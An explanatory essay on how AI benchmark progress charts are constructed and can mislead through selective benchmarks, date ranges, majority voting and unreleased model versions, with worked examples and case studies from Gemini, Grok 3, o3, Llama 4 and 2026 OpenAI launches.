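# How AI progress charts are selected, and how to check them

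## How an AI progress chart is made

An AI progress chart shows how AI is changing by plotting the results of AI models against release date, model generation or computing power. Most of the results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies publish these charts when they launch a model, and forecasters, investors and critics of the industry draw their own. Some charts show AI advancing quickly and others show it stalling, even though they may use the same scores.

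Two AI progress charts can differ and both be accurate. Whoever draws a chart has to decide which benchmark to use, how to test the models, which results to keep, where the dates begin and end, and how to scale the axis. Nearly all of these decisions have more than one reasonable option. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how much they can affect the chart.

### Benchmark and scores

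*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, defines a benchmark as a set of test data together with a metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a numerical score. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a well-known benchmark from 2020, has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*. Its score, like that of many benchmarks, is a percentage.

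Suppose an analyst wants to know how quickly AI is getting better at accounting. She writes 400 questions, each with one right answer, and gives them to eight models. All the names and numbers here are made up.

| Model | Release date | Right answers out of 400 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 80 | 20% |
| B | July 2024 | 104 | 26% |
| C | October 2024 | 96 | 24% |
| D | January 2025 | 160 | 40% |
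| E | July 2025 | 248 | 62% |
| F | October 2025 | 220 | 55% |
| G | January 2026 | 320 | 80% |
| H | July 2026 | 352 | 88% |

These scores hold only for the test settings she used: the number of attempts, the prompt, the tools and the amount of computing allowed. For example, a model with a 50% chance of getting each question right would average 50% with one attempt, but 75% if it had two independent attempts and needed only one to be right. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes several benchmarks that cap answers at 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model that explains itself first may run out of room before it answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of public AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators record such settings along with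 the results.

Even with fixed settings, a score is an estimate, because the 400 questions are only a sample of the accounting questions the analyst might have written. A different 400 would have produced a slightly different percentage, and this variation is called sampling error. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval. For model G, s is 0.8 and n is 400, so the standard error is 2 percentage points and the interval runs from about 76% to 84%. By the same calculation, the two-point gap between B and C is too small to show that B is the better model.

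HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164 questions, and a score of 84% on it is uncertain by about 5.6 points either way. MATH has 5,000 questions, and a score of 65% on it is uncertain by about 1.3 points. These margins assume that the questions are independent. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, the error is larger, and Miller found it three times as large in one real case. Comparing two models question by question usually reduces the error, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Still, *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, reports that a two-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions.

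### From scores to a line

The analyst now has eight points, with scores that rise and fall over time. She decides to show only frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, so she drops every model that scored below an earlier one. This removes C and F. Under this rule, the scores of the remaining six can only rise or stay level, and a run of disappointing launches would appear as a gap between points. The rule also slightly favours lucky scores, because among several equally good models, the one with the top score is probably one that sampling error pushed upward.

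How often the chart maker plots a point also matters, because the leading model changes often. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A chart with one point a year would leave out most of the models that have led since GPT-4.

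The chart maker next chooses the first and last dates. Over the whole period, the best score rises from 20% to 88%, or about 27 points a year. If the chart runs from July 2024 to January 2026, the score rises 54 points in eighteen months, or 36 a year. If it covers only the first half of 2026, the score rises 8 points, down from 18 in the previous six months. Depending on the dates chosen, the same accurate data can support a headline about AI progress speeding up or stalling.

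The slowdown at the end may be due to saturation, which means that the best models score so near the benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates them. No model can score above 100%, and if 30 of the 400 questions have wrong answers in the key, a model that always answers correctly gets 92.5%. Model H is already close to that. If the analyst had also tested two rivals of H and found scores of 87% and 86%, 400 questions would have been too few to tell the three apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, where the top models also bunch together but well short of the ceiling. It measures the bunching by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected noise, and rates 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. A flat stretch on a chart may therefore mean that the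 models have stopped improving, or that the test has too few hard questions left to measure their improvement.

The vertical axis can be linear or logarithmic. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 20% to 40% is as tall as the step from 60% to 80%. On a log scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 20% to 40% is as tall as the step from 40% to 80%. The January scores in the table are 20%, 40% and 80%, so they curve upward on a linear scale and form a straight line on a log scale. Their doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially, is one year. Analysts should label a log scale clearly, because readers expect a linear scale by default (Lo, Gupta and colleagues, *Misinformed by Visualization*, 2022).

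Finally she adds a trend line. The usual method picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the data points. For the six frontier points on a linear scale, that line rises 30 percentage points a year. It passes within about 5 percentage points of every data point, but it reaches 105% when extended to January 2027. The doubling trend does worse, reaching 160%.

No model can do either. Quantities without a fixed ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, avoid this problem, but their trends can change too. Other fields also have to deal with changing trends. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for scientists who study atmospheric ozone, recommends checking that a straight line suits the data before reporting one, and stating the trend's size and uncertainty. It recommends fitting separate straight segments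 where the slope visibly changes.

### Selective, false and simplified charts

The analyst left something out at almost every step, as does everyone who draws a chart. The essay *When Is a Chart "True?"* sorts these choices into data selection, data processing, visual representation and framing, which covers titles and notes. It also argues that only the conclusions people draw from a chart can be true or false, not the chart itself. That seems slightly too generous to charts with wrong numbers, but the essay is right to emphasize the conclusions.

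A progress chart is selective if its message would change under another defensible choice that the reader does not see. *Finding Convincing Views to Endorse a Claim* (2024), a database research paper, defines cherry-picking in nearly the same way, as resting a claim on details of a query that may seem natural but are crucial for supporting the claim rather than its opposite. The chart of early 2026 titled "AI progress stalls" is selective if its readers see neither the earlier scores nor any mention of the ceiling. The same data would make a fair chart with the title "Gains slow on a nearly saturated accounting test" and the older points in grey.

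A false chart contains an error, such as a score of 90% for model G when it answered 320 of 400 questions correctly (80%), or a bar drawn at twice the proper height. The analyst cannot defend either error as a reasonable choice. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025), which tests how well AI models read misleading charts, likewise lists cherry-picking separately from bars that do not match their values.

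Ordinary simplification doesn't change the conclusion. The analyst may round her scores or omit models C and F, and a reader who restores the exact scores and missing models will still conclude that scores rose steeply between 2024 and 2026. A single striking example can also be legitimate if the full data support the same conclusion. Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023) accept in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* that one data point can illustrate a larger body of evidence, as long as readers can access the rest.

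An alternative choice counts against a chart only if it is "defensible", because with enough ingenuity one can find an odd choice that overturns almost any chart. For start and end dates, *MithraDetective* (Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measures the "support" of a claimed trend, the share of possible pairs of start and end points that are consistent with it. In the paper's example, someone could back the claim that summers in Detroit are colder than winters with real temperatures from a chilly summer hour and a mild winter one, but the claim's support is 0.001.

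The six frontier points in the accounting chart make 15 pairs of an earlier and a later date. All 15 support the claim that scores rose, but only 5 show a rise of at least 35 points a year, and only 2 show a rise of less than 20. By this measure, both headlines have weak support, and the one about a wall has less. But the measure gives every pair the same weight, while a claim about what is happening now should rest on the latest points. A recent slowdown would have little support at first even if it were real. The count can show that a claim depends on its dates, but not whether those dates were the right ones for the question.

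None of this requires an intention to deceive. Lisnic and colleagues studied 9,958 Twitter posts with charts about COVID-19. In many of the misleading ones, the person posting had taken a sound chart from a reputable source and added a claim that the data did not support. When four people rated 400 of the posts for deceptiveness, they agreed so little (0.243 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) that the researchers examined the posts' reasoning instead. Violations of design rules, such as cut-off axes, were also a poor guide to reasoning errors, appearing in 11% of posts with such errors and 13% of posts without.

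Looking carefully at the chart is therefore not enough. Lo and colleagues point out that, with manipulated data in general, a viewer can spot a cut-off axis in the image but needs to know the context to notice a problem with the underlying data. Chart-makers can supply some of that context. Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, showed 500 people persuasive charts of COVID-19 figures and share prices, some with extra lines for comparison. People who saw the extra lines judged more accurately how the highlighted country or company ranked among the rest, even when the researchers had picked those lines at random.

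### Who publishes the charts

The companies that build the leading models, known in the field as laboratories, publish launch charts, which are charts or tables of scores in the announcement of a new model. They want to show that the model beats its rivals and predecessors. In December 2023, for instance, Google's chief executive announced that a version of its Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on that benchmark. According to The Markup, companies hope to impress consumers, investors and fellow researchers with such results. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) calls the benchmarks in these announcements "flexible narrative devices".

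Forecasters want to know how fast AI is improving and when it might reach some threshold, so they care most about the part of the line beyond the last data point. Investors want to show that a technology is on track to be worth a lot of money. Skeptics want to show that progress is slowing, or that high scores overstate what the models can do in practice.

A chart-maker's motive can be a reason to check a chart, but it doesn't show whether the chart is wrong. Even if the accounting analyst turned out to be a skeptic or to work for the maker of model H, the model would still have answered 352 questions correctly and the gain in early 2026 would still be 8 points. If she were a skeptic, she might also be right that something had changed. A missing detail doesn't prove that someone hid it, either. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in *Towards Best Practices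 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and transparent AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", so a chart-maker who leaves out the test settings may just be following common practice. Whatever the reason for the omission, the reader has to find the missing scores and settings and check whether they still support the headline.

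## Which benchmarks are on the chart

Developers usually test a new model on more benchmarks than they show in its announcement, so a launch chart is a selection from results that outsiders mostly can't see. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) points out that developers have dozens of benchmarks to choose from. The easiest way to make a model look good is to show only the ones where it beats the competition. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o, for example, included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to present Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four, but had no way to know.

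### What developers showed in 2025

Baack and colleagues studied how common such differences are. They looked at the 139 models released in 2025 by 11 prominent developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and recorded every benchmark in each model's main announcement. They left out research papers and model cards, the more technical documents that often accompany a release. They counted different sizes of the same model as one release and minor variants of a benchmark as one benchmark.

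Of the 139 announcements, 27 mentioned no benchmarks. The other 112 mentioned 231 different benchmarks between them. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer each, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one announcement. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of all announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

Developers describe the same benchmark in different ways, so the researchers built their own taxonomy from what each benchmark's creators said it tested. It has 22 categories in eight groups: general knowledge, specialized knowledge (mathematics and coding), information retrieval, images and sound, users' preferences, basic abilities such as following instructions, multi-step tasks with tools, and languages. The researchers then compared these categories with the developers' labels. LiveCodeBench's creators describe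 it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Several developers labeled it as reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks help a company tell a story of progress more than they help anyone compare models, so they call them narrative devices. They also point out that developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models.

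The study has limits, most of which the researchers state. One year of data can't show whether the practice is growing. The missing model cards may contain results that the announcements lack. Only one researcher assigned the categories, although the others reviewed them. The most detailed analysis covers just five popular tests of general knowledge.

A bigger problem is that the benchmarks would probably be fragmented even if nobody cherry-picked. The 139 releases include models that produce images, audio or video, and a company launching a coding model has no reason to report an image generation test. Based on the percentages in the study's appendix, the categories for images, sound and video contain about 79 entries, though a benchmark can be in more than one category. A small, cheap model also has different selling points from a flagship.

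The two headline percentages are also easy to misread because they count each benchmark once, no matter how many announcements include it. Suppose 11 developers all report the same ten benchmarks, and each adds five that no other developer reports. Of the 65 benchmarks, 55 (85%) belong to a single developer, yet any two of the charts share ten of their fifteen rows. The real announcements overlapped far less, but 74.5% of them included at least one of five general-knowledge tests.

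The fragmentation shows that models are hard to compare, but not that anyone hid a bad score. Showing that would require the scores developers left out, which the researchers did not collect. The shifting labels are better evidence for their conclusion, because a company that presents LiveCodeBench as a coding test in one release and as something else in the next has changed how it presents the benchmark.

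### The best five of twenty

Suppose a developer compares two equally good models on 20 benchmarks. The differences between their scores are pure noise, independent across benchmarks, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. This is a modest amount of noise, since the chance difference between two scores that each have a standard error of 2 points has a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

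If the developer shows all 20 results, its model will on average have no lead. But about half of the differences will favour it, some by a good margin. For 20 draws from a normal distribution with this spread, the five largest are on average 3.7, 2.8, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.5 points. A developer that shows only its five best benchmarks will therefore report an average lead of about 2.4 points over an equally good model.

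The developer's model will also almost always lead on every benchmark in the chart, because the chance that at least five of the 20 differences favour it is over 99%. In nearly 99% of cases, both companies could find five wins among the same 20 results, so each could publish an accurate chart showing its own model ahead on every benchmark shown.

Showing more benchmarks helps, though more slowly than one might hope:

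| Benchmarks shown, out of 20 | Average lead, independent noise | Average lead, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 5 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Best 10 | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Best 15 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| All 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last column covers the case where the differences tend to go the same way. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of r, each difference has a part that all 20 share and a part of its own. Selecting benchmarks can only increase the lead through the second part, so the expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − r), which is one half at a correlation of 0.75. But correlation makes the complete chart less reliable, because the shared part doesn't average out. The mean of all 20 differences has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points if the noise is independent and 1.7 if the correlation is 0.75.

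Scores on real benchmarks are correlated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each AI model a single capability number and used it to predict the model's scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained on average 81% of the variation. Cherry-picking is still possible, because most of that correlation comes from comparing strong models with weak ones. When two models are equally capable overall, their scores differ because of noise and specialization. Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

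When models specialize by subject, a developer can choose among whole groups of benchmarks. Suppose the 20 benchmarks fall into four subjects of five each, and the differences are identical within a subject but independent between subjects. A developer who shows only the best subject still gets an average lead of 2.1 points. The lead within that subject may well be real, and the chart would mislead only readers who took it as a comparison of the models overall.

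### Benchmarks that developers don't report

The same paper includes a direct test for selective reporting, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources, so the data include results that developers never announced.

In the statistical model behind the capability number, an AI model with capability C has a predicted score of σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark with difficulty D. Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply the score rises. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

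For the test, Ho and colleagues divided benchmarks by whether any of eight large developers had ever published a score on them. The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. They compared the nine reported benchmarks that remained, including SWE-bench Verified and the mathematics test FrontierMath, with the ten unreported ones that had the most data. If developers tune their models to the benchmarks they report, or report only those on which their models score well, models should look more capable on the reported set.

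Estimated capabilities were slightly higher on the benchmarks that developers reported. The gap was 0.12 units, or between two and three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. To see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large, Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups. They ran this test with different benchmarks fixing the scale and got p-values from 0.1 to 0.37. The average was 0.22, meaning that random groups matched the observed gap about one time in five. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimize for benchmarks or report them strategically.

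This is a weak null result. The analysis covers only 19 benchmarks, and repeating it with a different one fixing the scale doesn't add more benchmarks. If the random gaps roughly follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the gap would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant. By the paper's estimate, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so the test could have missed a bias large enough to reorder all ten.

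The study also doesn't quite test the best-five problem, because it counted a benchmark as reported if any of the eight developers had published a score on it even once. If Anthropic features coding tests and Google features tests with images, both kinds land in the reported set, and each company's results on the other's favourites dilute its advantage on its own. A benchmark that a developer shows in one launch and drops from the next still counts as reported. The result is therefore some evidence against a large, general inflation of popular benchmarks, but very little evidence about any particular chart. Google DeepMind, part of one of the companies examined, funded the work and employed two of its five authors.

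In another check, Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and re-estimated the yearly improvement each time. In 95% of cases, the estimate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. Random omission is a less severe test than deliberate selection, but the result suggests that the choice of benchmarks matters less for measuring AI progress over three years than for comparing two models released in the same month.

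### OpenAI's launches of 2026

Readers can compare a launch chart with the developer's previous one, with rivals' charts and with outside tests, though they can't see the developer's unpublished scores. OpenAI's 2026 launches are a good example because the company published long tables only two months apart.

In June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model. The company said it was sharing evaluations "highlighting improved agentic capabilities" and would share a wider set later, which it did at the general launch on July 9. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) has 39 rows, many with scores for models from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI launched a successor in September, and the table in its *GPT-6 Astra* has 40 rows.

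Of the 39 rows in July, 21 returned in September, some in newer versions, and 18 did not. These are some of the rows on which Sol had a rival:

| Row in July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival | In September |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 64.6% | 80.3% | Dropped |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 58% | 61.7% | Dropped |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (mathematics) | 89% | 87% | Dropped |
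| gdp.pdf (multimodal) | 30.7% | 29.8% | Dropped |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (harder mathematics) | 83% | 87.8% | Kept, Astra leads |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 73.5% | 78% | Kept, Astra leads |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 58.9 | 59.9 | Kept, Astra trails |

SWE-Bench Pro is the most suspicious omission. Sol had trailed Anthropic's best model by almost 16 points on it, and OpenAI explained many changes in the footnotes to the September table, but not this one. The evidence of cherry-picking is weaker across the whole table. Among rows that had included a rival's score, Sol had trailed on five of the 11 that were dropped (45%) and four of the 16 that returned (25%). If OpenAI had picked 11 of these 27 rows to drop at random, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of dropping at least five of the nine on which Sol had trailed. The difference is in the direction cherry-picking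 would produce, but chance could easily explain it.

Developers can also have good reasons to drop a benchmark. One is saturation. Sol had already scored 96.7% on a set of hacking challenges that disappeared in September. The benchmark may also turn out to be faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the system reported major flaws in 25.7% of them. Some of those reports are false alarms, but the researchers confirmed many others against fixes that the benchmarks' maintainers had made independently. OpenAI had earlier retired SWE-bench Verified, a different benchmark from SWE-Bench Pro, because its grading was unreliable. The audit flagged both tasks that OpenAI had cited as examples.

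A dropped row breaks the line on a progress chart, whatever the reason for dropping it. All five of July's "self-improvement" rows, which tested how well models do AI research, are missing in September. Readers would have to look elsewhere to see whether Astra was better than Sol at speeding up AI research.

The new rows deserve attention too, because they made the gain from Sol to Astra look bigger. The median gain was about 6 points among the 21 rows that carried over, and about 13 among the 12 new rows on capabilities with scores for both models. This may be because newer tests leave more room to improve. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Sol scored 88.8% in the version OpenAI used in July and 37.3% in the version it used in September.

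Rivals' charts show what a developer might have been expected to report. R&D World (2026) tabulated the scores Anthropic published in June for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alongside those from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5. Both companies had reported Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. With tools, GPT-5.5 scored 52.2% and Mythos 5 scored 64.5%. OpenAI left this benchmark out in July and brought it back in September, with 57.2% for Astra, 65.0% for Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 and an empty cell for Sol.

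OpenAI would not have brought that row back if it had only wanted to show wins. It also added FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that Anthropic had featured in its June launch. According to The Decoder, Fable 5 scored more than twice as high on it as Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's September table, Astra narrowly loses to Fable 5 on both versions of FrontierCode.

It also helps to check who wrote each test. OpenAI wrote at least 11 of the 40 in the September chart. Eight have "internal" in their names, two have "OpenAI", and the company describes another as internal in the text. Four of these 11 include a rival's score, and Astra beats the rival on all four. The five tests on which Astra trails a rival all come from outside organizations. A company may write its own test because no good one exists, and six of the September tests measure how safely models behave, a subject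 that Baack and colleagues found in none of the 2025 announcements. But outsiders can't easily check an unpublished test, and the company that wrote it knows best what its own models are good at. OpenAI isn't the only company that uses its own tests. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of BioMysteryBench, a biology test that Anthropic developed and then used to present Fable 5.

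Their own benchmark is one source of outside results. It has about 100 everyday tasks, such as recognizing images and extracting information, and runs every day for less than $50. In the second half of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 frequently swapped places at the top. Going by OpenAI's July table, Sol should have stayed comfortably ahead of GPT-5.5. With so few tasks, though, differences of several points may be noise.

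Outside tests have complications too. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and reported that the result depended heavily on how it treated certain runs. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the report before publication. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when another model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and much lower when testers counted refusals as failures.

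Sometimes the launch chart already includes the outside result. OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model, but its launch table includes the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one number. Astra scores 61.2, behind three Anthropic models, the best of which scores 65.7. OpenAI's earlier model, Sol, scores 60.9, so OpenAI gained 0.3 points on the index in two months. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, the score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%, although OpenAI changed some of the test settings for Astra. The Next Web's (2026) report on the launch cited ARC-AGI-3 and three other benchmarks, with gains of 15 to 92 points. A reporter who cited the index instead could have written that OpenAI had stalled.

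## How the scores were obtained and drawn

Two companies that report the same benchmark may have tested their models differently. One company may let its model try each question once, while the other submits the most common of 64 answers. One model may run code while the other works without tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), for example, warns readers not to directly compare mathematics scores obtained with tools to those of models without tools. Companies may also use different subsets of the questions, or test a version of the model that customers can't get.

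A single setting can change a benchmark score more than a new generation of models does. Kellogg (2025) reproduced OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in *Bluesky Thread*. GPT-5 scored 74.9% with "thinking", or reasoning at length before answering, and 52.8% without it. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, scored 69.1%. Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 22.1 points, while GPT-5 with thinking scored 5.8 points higher than o3.

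### Attempts and majority votes

With majority voting, a tester asks the model the same question many times and submits the most common answer. This helps most when the model's wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model attempts a question 64 times, with a 40% chance of being right each time. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten alternatives, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. But if its wrong answers are all the same, the right answer will be the most common only about 4% of the time. The expected score from a single attempt is 40% in both cases, so a reader can't work out the voted score from it.

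Google used a form of voting to get the 90.0% on MMLU that it announced for Gemini Ultra in December 2023. It displayed this score beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, with a footnote that the earlier models' evaluations "use different prompting techniques". GPT-4 had answered after seeing five example questions, while Gemini had reasoned through each question 32 times. According to the technical report, which the newsletter thezvi quotes, Gemini submitted the consensus answer if enough of the attempts agreed, and otherwise answered without reasoning. Google set the threshold on a separate set of questions.

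Which model scored higher depended on the method. With five examples and no voting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to *Gemini vs. GPT4* by the Hugging Face user patrickvonplaten. The Decoder noted that the technical report had results for both methods, and that Gemini led only with the more complex one. Google's claim that Gemini outperformed human experts also depended on the method, because Google put the experts' score at 89.8%, about six points above Gemini's score with the standard prompt.

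A week later Microsoft did the same for GPT-4. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's researchers got a score of 90.10% from GPT-4 with an elaborate prompting method called Medprompt+. To two decimal places, Gemini's score was 90.04%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?*. GPT-4's lead was fewer than ten questions on a test of about 15,000.

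In February 2025, xAI ran into a similar dispute over Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives the model 93.3% on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 at "cons@64", short for the consensus of 64 attempts. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing this to a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* collects the numbers:

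| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not in the comparison |

With one attempt each, both of xAI's Grok models score lower than o3-mini-high. The smaller Grok model scores higher than the larger one with one attempt, but lower with 64.

xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin called the accusation "Completely Wrong", LatestLY reports, and replied that xAI had "just used the same method you guys used". OpenAI had indeed mixed the two kinds of score in an earlier chart. But as Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI had given the voting to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini-high could beat it with a single attempt. Mixing the scores worked against the model OpenAI was promoting, while xAI's mixing favoured its own.

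Some people in the dispute made a better case for xAI by pointing out that one attempt each isn't an equal test either unless the models use similar amounts of computing. A model can think for a short or long time within a single attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 produced 22% fewer output tokens than o3, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), so a chart that held computing equal would probably have shown a slightly larger gain for GPT-5 over o3.

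### Models that customers could not use

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3 and said that it had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. Most rivals scored around 2%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that OpenAI released o3 the following April and that the model scored about 10% in Epoch's own test.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap between the two scores: OpenAI may have used more computing power, it may have used better "scaffolding" (the software around the model that lets it work in steps and use tools), and it had tested on 180 problems where Epoch used 290. The model was different too. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reports that OpenAI said it had tuned the released version for speed. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said in December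 that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power while answering.

The December announcement also contained a lower score. Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that the announcement had one figure of at most 10% and another of at least 25%, and that Epoch didn't know what the higher one meant. He was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that level of performance from the model.

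Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch was still finalizing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, add that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, and argue that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The Decoder quotes Glazer as believing that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, though Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set.

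Branford and Kraft are right that a company shouldn't hold the answers to a test it uses in its advertising. But the two December scores suggest that the amount of computing explains most of the gap with Epoch's result. If o3 had memorized solutions, it should have done well even with little computing, but its lower score was close to what Epoch found for the released model.

The model version plotted can greatly change a progress chart. In August 2025, OpenAI reported FrontierMath scores of 15.8% for the released o3 and 26.3% for the new GPT-5, both with Python. A chart of these scores shows a rise of two thirds, while a chart of the two launch headlines shows almost no progress in eight months, from just over 25% to 26.3%.

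The nonprofit ARC Prize saw a similar drop on its own test of abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-1. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December preview of o3 scored 76% with low compute and 88% with high compute, while the released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and offered less compute than the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but said it hadn't trained the released model directly on that dataset.

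On its high setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks before failing or timing out, and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given it a score of about 30%. ARC Prize published neither figure on its leaderboard, because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first.

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is a clearer case of a company promoting one model with another's score. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by asking people to choose the better of two answers. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but that Meta had optimized it for conversation and released a different version. The released version ranked 32nd when it was added, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

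Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena didn't forbid customized models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name. But in a statement quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and it changed its policies. According to Branford and Kraft, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

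### Settings in the small print

By August 2025, OpenAI was labelling individual rows of its benchmark tables with the reasoning effort, the tools and sometimes the grader. Companies often rely on results published by others for their rivals' scores. xAI's table for Grok 4.6, from August 2026, compares four models on ten benchmarks. *The table was honest*, a blog post by Onyx Digital Intelligence, quotes the table's footnote on other companies' scores: "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". Using the best available results favours the rivals, which have seven of the ten winning scores. But the best published score may come from a run with more attempts or a bigger budget than xAI gave its own model, so a reader has to trace each number to its source to find out.

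Independent testers can disclose more, since they run every model themselves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* prints the full prompt and states that models can run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem. At 660,000 tokens, a model has to submit an answer.

Even a single tester's settings change over time. In November 2025, Epoch AI increased the token budget tenfold because models kept running out, and it retested only a selection of recent, strong models. If a line joins an older model's score from before the change to a newer model's score from after it, some of the apparent progress may come from the larger budget. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after that release aren't directly comparable either.

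### How much of a lead is noise

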